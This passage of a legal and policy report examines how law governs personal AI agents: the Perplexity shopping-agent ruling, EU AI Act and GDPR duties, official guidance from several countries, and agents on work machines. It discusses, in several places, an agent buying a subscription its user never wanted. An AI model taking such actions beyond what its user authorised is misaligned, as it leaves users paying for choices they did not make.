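Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute lets retailers bar this traffic, but the ruling was narrower. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on these facts. They said different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of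 service, so a user whose agent breaks them might lose her account.

Where the agent runs could matter a great deal. An agent on a cloud computer, such as one of OpenAI's Dots, may contact a website directly from machines its provider controls. The Ninth Circuit's main reason for ruling against Amazon would then be much weaker, even though the user had given the same instruction and permission.

China had a similar dispute in December 2025, when a phone made by ZTE let ByteDance's Doubao assistant operate other companies' apps. Some users had trouble signing in to WeChat, and ByteDance then restricted what the assistant could do. Some voluntary Chinese industry standards call for "double authorization", in which the company that runs the other app has to agree as well as the user. This gives platforms some protection against careless agents, but it also lets them shut out agents that compete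 with their own.

### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. A system that sorts job applicants can be high-risk, while one that files its user's own expense claims is not. The AI Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July this year, changed several of the Act's dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

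| Duty | Does it reach a personal computer-use agent? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Yes, when the agent deals directly with people, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way software can detect | Probably, for much of what it writes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
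| Document general-purpose AI models, and manage the risks of the most capable | Indirectly, through the company that makes the model | August 2025 |
| Human oversight and automatic logging for stand-alone high-risk systems | Only if it is meant for a listed purpose, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI built into regulated products | Rarely | 2 August 2028 |

The two high-risk dates come from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Both dates were originally earlier, so older accounts of the Act often give August 2026 as the start of human oversight. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. In July, the European Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices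 sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

If the man who came to buy Matt Robb's keyboard had been in the EU, that duty would probably have required Meta to design Muse so that he knew an AI was writing. The duty falls on the provider, and the Act largely exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Act's human oversight rule requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Its logging rule requires these systems to record events automatically. A user would want similar safeguards for an agent that works overnight, but the Act doesn't give her a right to them when the agent only handles her expenses.

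Enforcement may also be limited at first. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most capable models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### What data-protection law asks of the provider

The GDPR often matters more than the AI Act for a personal agent. It exempts people managing purely personal affairs, but not companies that process their data for them. The provider needs a legal basis for what it does with a user's mailbox, must collect no more data than the purpose requires, and must choose default settings that protect privacy.

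Reading the hotel's invoice is easy to justify, because the user asked for it. The letter from her doctor contains health data, so reading it generally requires the user's explicit consent or another special ground. Her sister never agreed to anything, so the provider would usually have to argue that its legitimate interest in reading the sister's emails outweighs the sister's interests. Training a model on any of these messages is a separate purpose and needs its own justification.

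The provider must also keep the data secure and assess the risks beforehand when they are likely to be high. If it relies on consent, it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The user can also ask for a copy of her personal data, which might include much of what the provider's logs contain about a disputed night. These duties have less effect on an open-source agent that runs entirely on her laptop, since its developer may never receive any data.

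### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for organizations that deploy AI agents in January 2026. It is probably the most practical of the official documents. The same month, the UK Information Commissioner's Office published a report on how existing data-protection law might apply to agentic AI, but the report isn't formal guidance. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization in companies, which consists mostly of questions for industry. China's Personal Information Protection Law dates from 2021 and doesn't mention agents, but it binds companies whose agents handle personal data on phones.

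| | Singapore's framework | UK Information Commissioner | NIST's concept paper | China's personal information law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Tell users what the agent can do and which data it can access | A legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data | Asks how an agent can prove what a person has delegated to it | Informed and voluntary, with separate consent for sensitive data |
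| Confirmation | Human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions | Safeguards, including human involvement, for significant automated decisions | Asks how to tie a human approval to an agent's identity | No rule for individual agent actions |
| Visibility | Monitor agents after launch | Explain clearly how the agent uses personal data | Includes transparency among its topics | Explain the purpose and method of processing |
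| Logs | Record what agents do | Keep evidence of compliance | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof and traceable to a person | Keep risk assessments and processing records for at least three years |
| Stopping | Have a way to take a faulty agent offline | Respect objections and withdrawn consent | Asks how to revoke an agent's credentials | Make consent easy to withdraw |
| Binding? | No | The report isn't, but the law behind it is | No | Yes |

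The evidence on prompt fatigue favors Singapore's checkpoints over asking about every action. But the framework leaves each organization the difficult task of deciding which actions are significant. The data-protection rules give users enforceable rights over their information, but an agent could respect all of those rights and still buy a subscription the user didn't want.

The UK also has guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to process refunds. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent does something illegal. The guidance is explanatory, but the consumer law it describes is binding.

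### Agents on staff machines

Employees may not feel able to refuse an agent on their work laptops, so European data-protection regulators doubt that their consent is usually valid. An employer generally needs another legal basis and must tell staff what the agent collects and why.

Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends largely on how the employer uses the agent's records. They probably don't apply if the agent files expenses and the finance department checks disputed claims against its log, but they probably do if the employer uses an AI system to evaluate staff from the same log. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for employment, among other areas, to December 2027. From then on, an employer will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An employer that turns a general-purpose agent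 into a tool for ranking job candidates can also take on the heavier duties of a provider.

Some national and state laws go further. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use. Staff may not learn from such a notice that an agent can also act in their name, so a careful employer would explain that separately.

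The employer should also normally answer to outsiders for what the agent does. If the IT department chose the agent, set its permissions and left it running overnight, it would be unfair to discipline an employee because the agent accepted a subscription under her name. She might share the blame if she had told it to buy whatever it needed. The log therefore has to record her instructions separately from her employer's settings.

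### Are new rules needed?

The case for new mandatory rules starts with agents that nobody will answer for. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has died, dissolved or hidden its identity. It proposes requiring every agent to be registered to a legally responsible person before doing significant business. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would make someone other than the AI agent, such as the deployer, bear the duties that a human agent owes.

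Registration would do little to settle the dispute over the subscription, because everyone knows whose account the agent used and the disagreement is about who should pay. It would also burden people who run a small open-source agent at home. It makes more sense for agents that trade with strangers under no recognizable name, because the other side may have nobody to sue.

A better argument for new rules is that liability works badly for small losses. If 100,000 users each lose $75 to unwanted subscriptions, the total is $7.5 million, but no single user has much reason to hire a lawyer. The provider may hold the only complete log, and its terms of service may make the user bear the loss. Lawsuits also come too late for someone whose private messages have already gone to the wrong person.

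On the other side, existing law is more adaptable than it looks. UETA is 27 years old and still gives a plausible answer to whether an agent can make a contract. Consumer, data-protection and tort law already apply to the companies involved. The products also change quickly, and a law requiring approval for every purchase, for instance, could lock in constant prompts that people learn to click through. The Ninth Circuit was similarly cautious and said it was not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI.

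Existing law seems good enough to decide most disputes between a user and a merchant. It is weaker on disputes between a user and her agent's provider, because the provider writes the terms, designs the controls and often keeps the evidence. New legislation could focus on that relationship, for example by making the provider pay for recurring charges the user never confirmed and by giving her a right to the agent's log. Neither rule would require the government to license agents.
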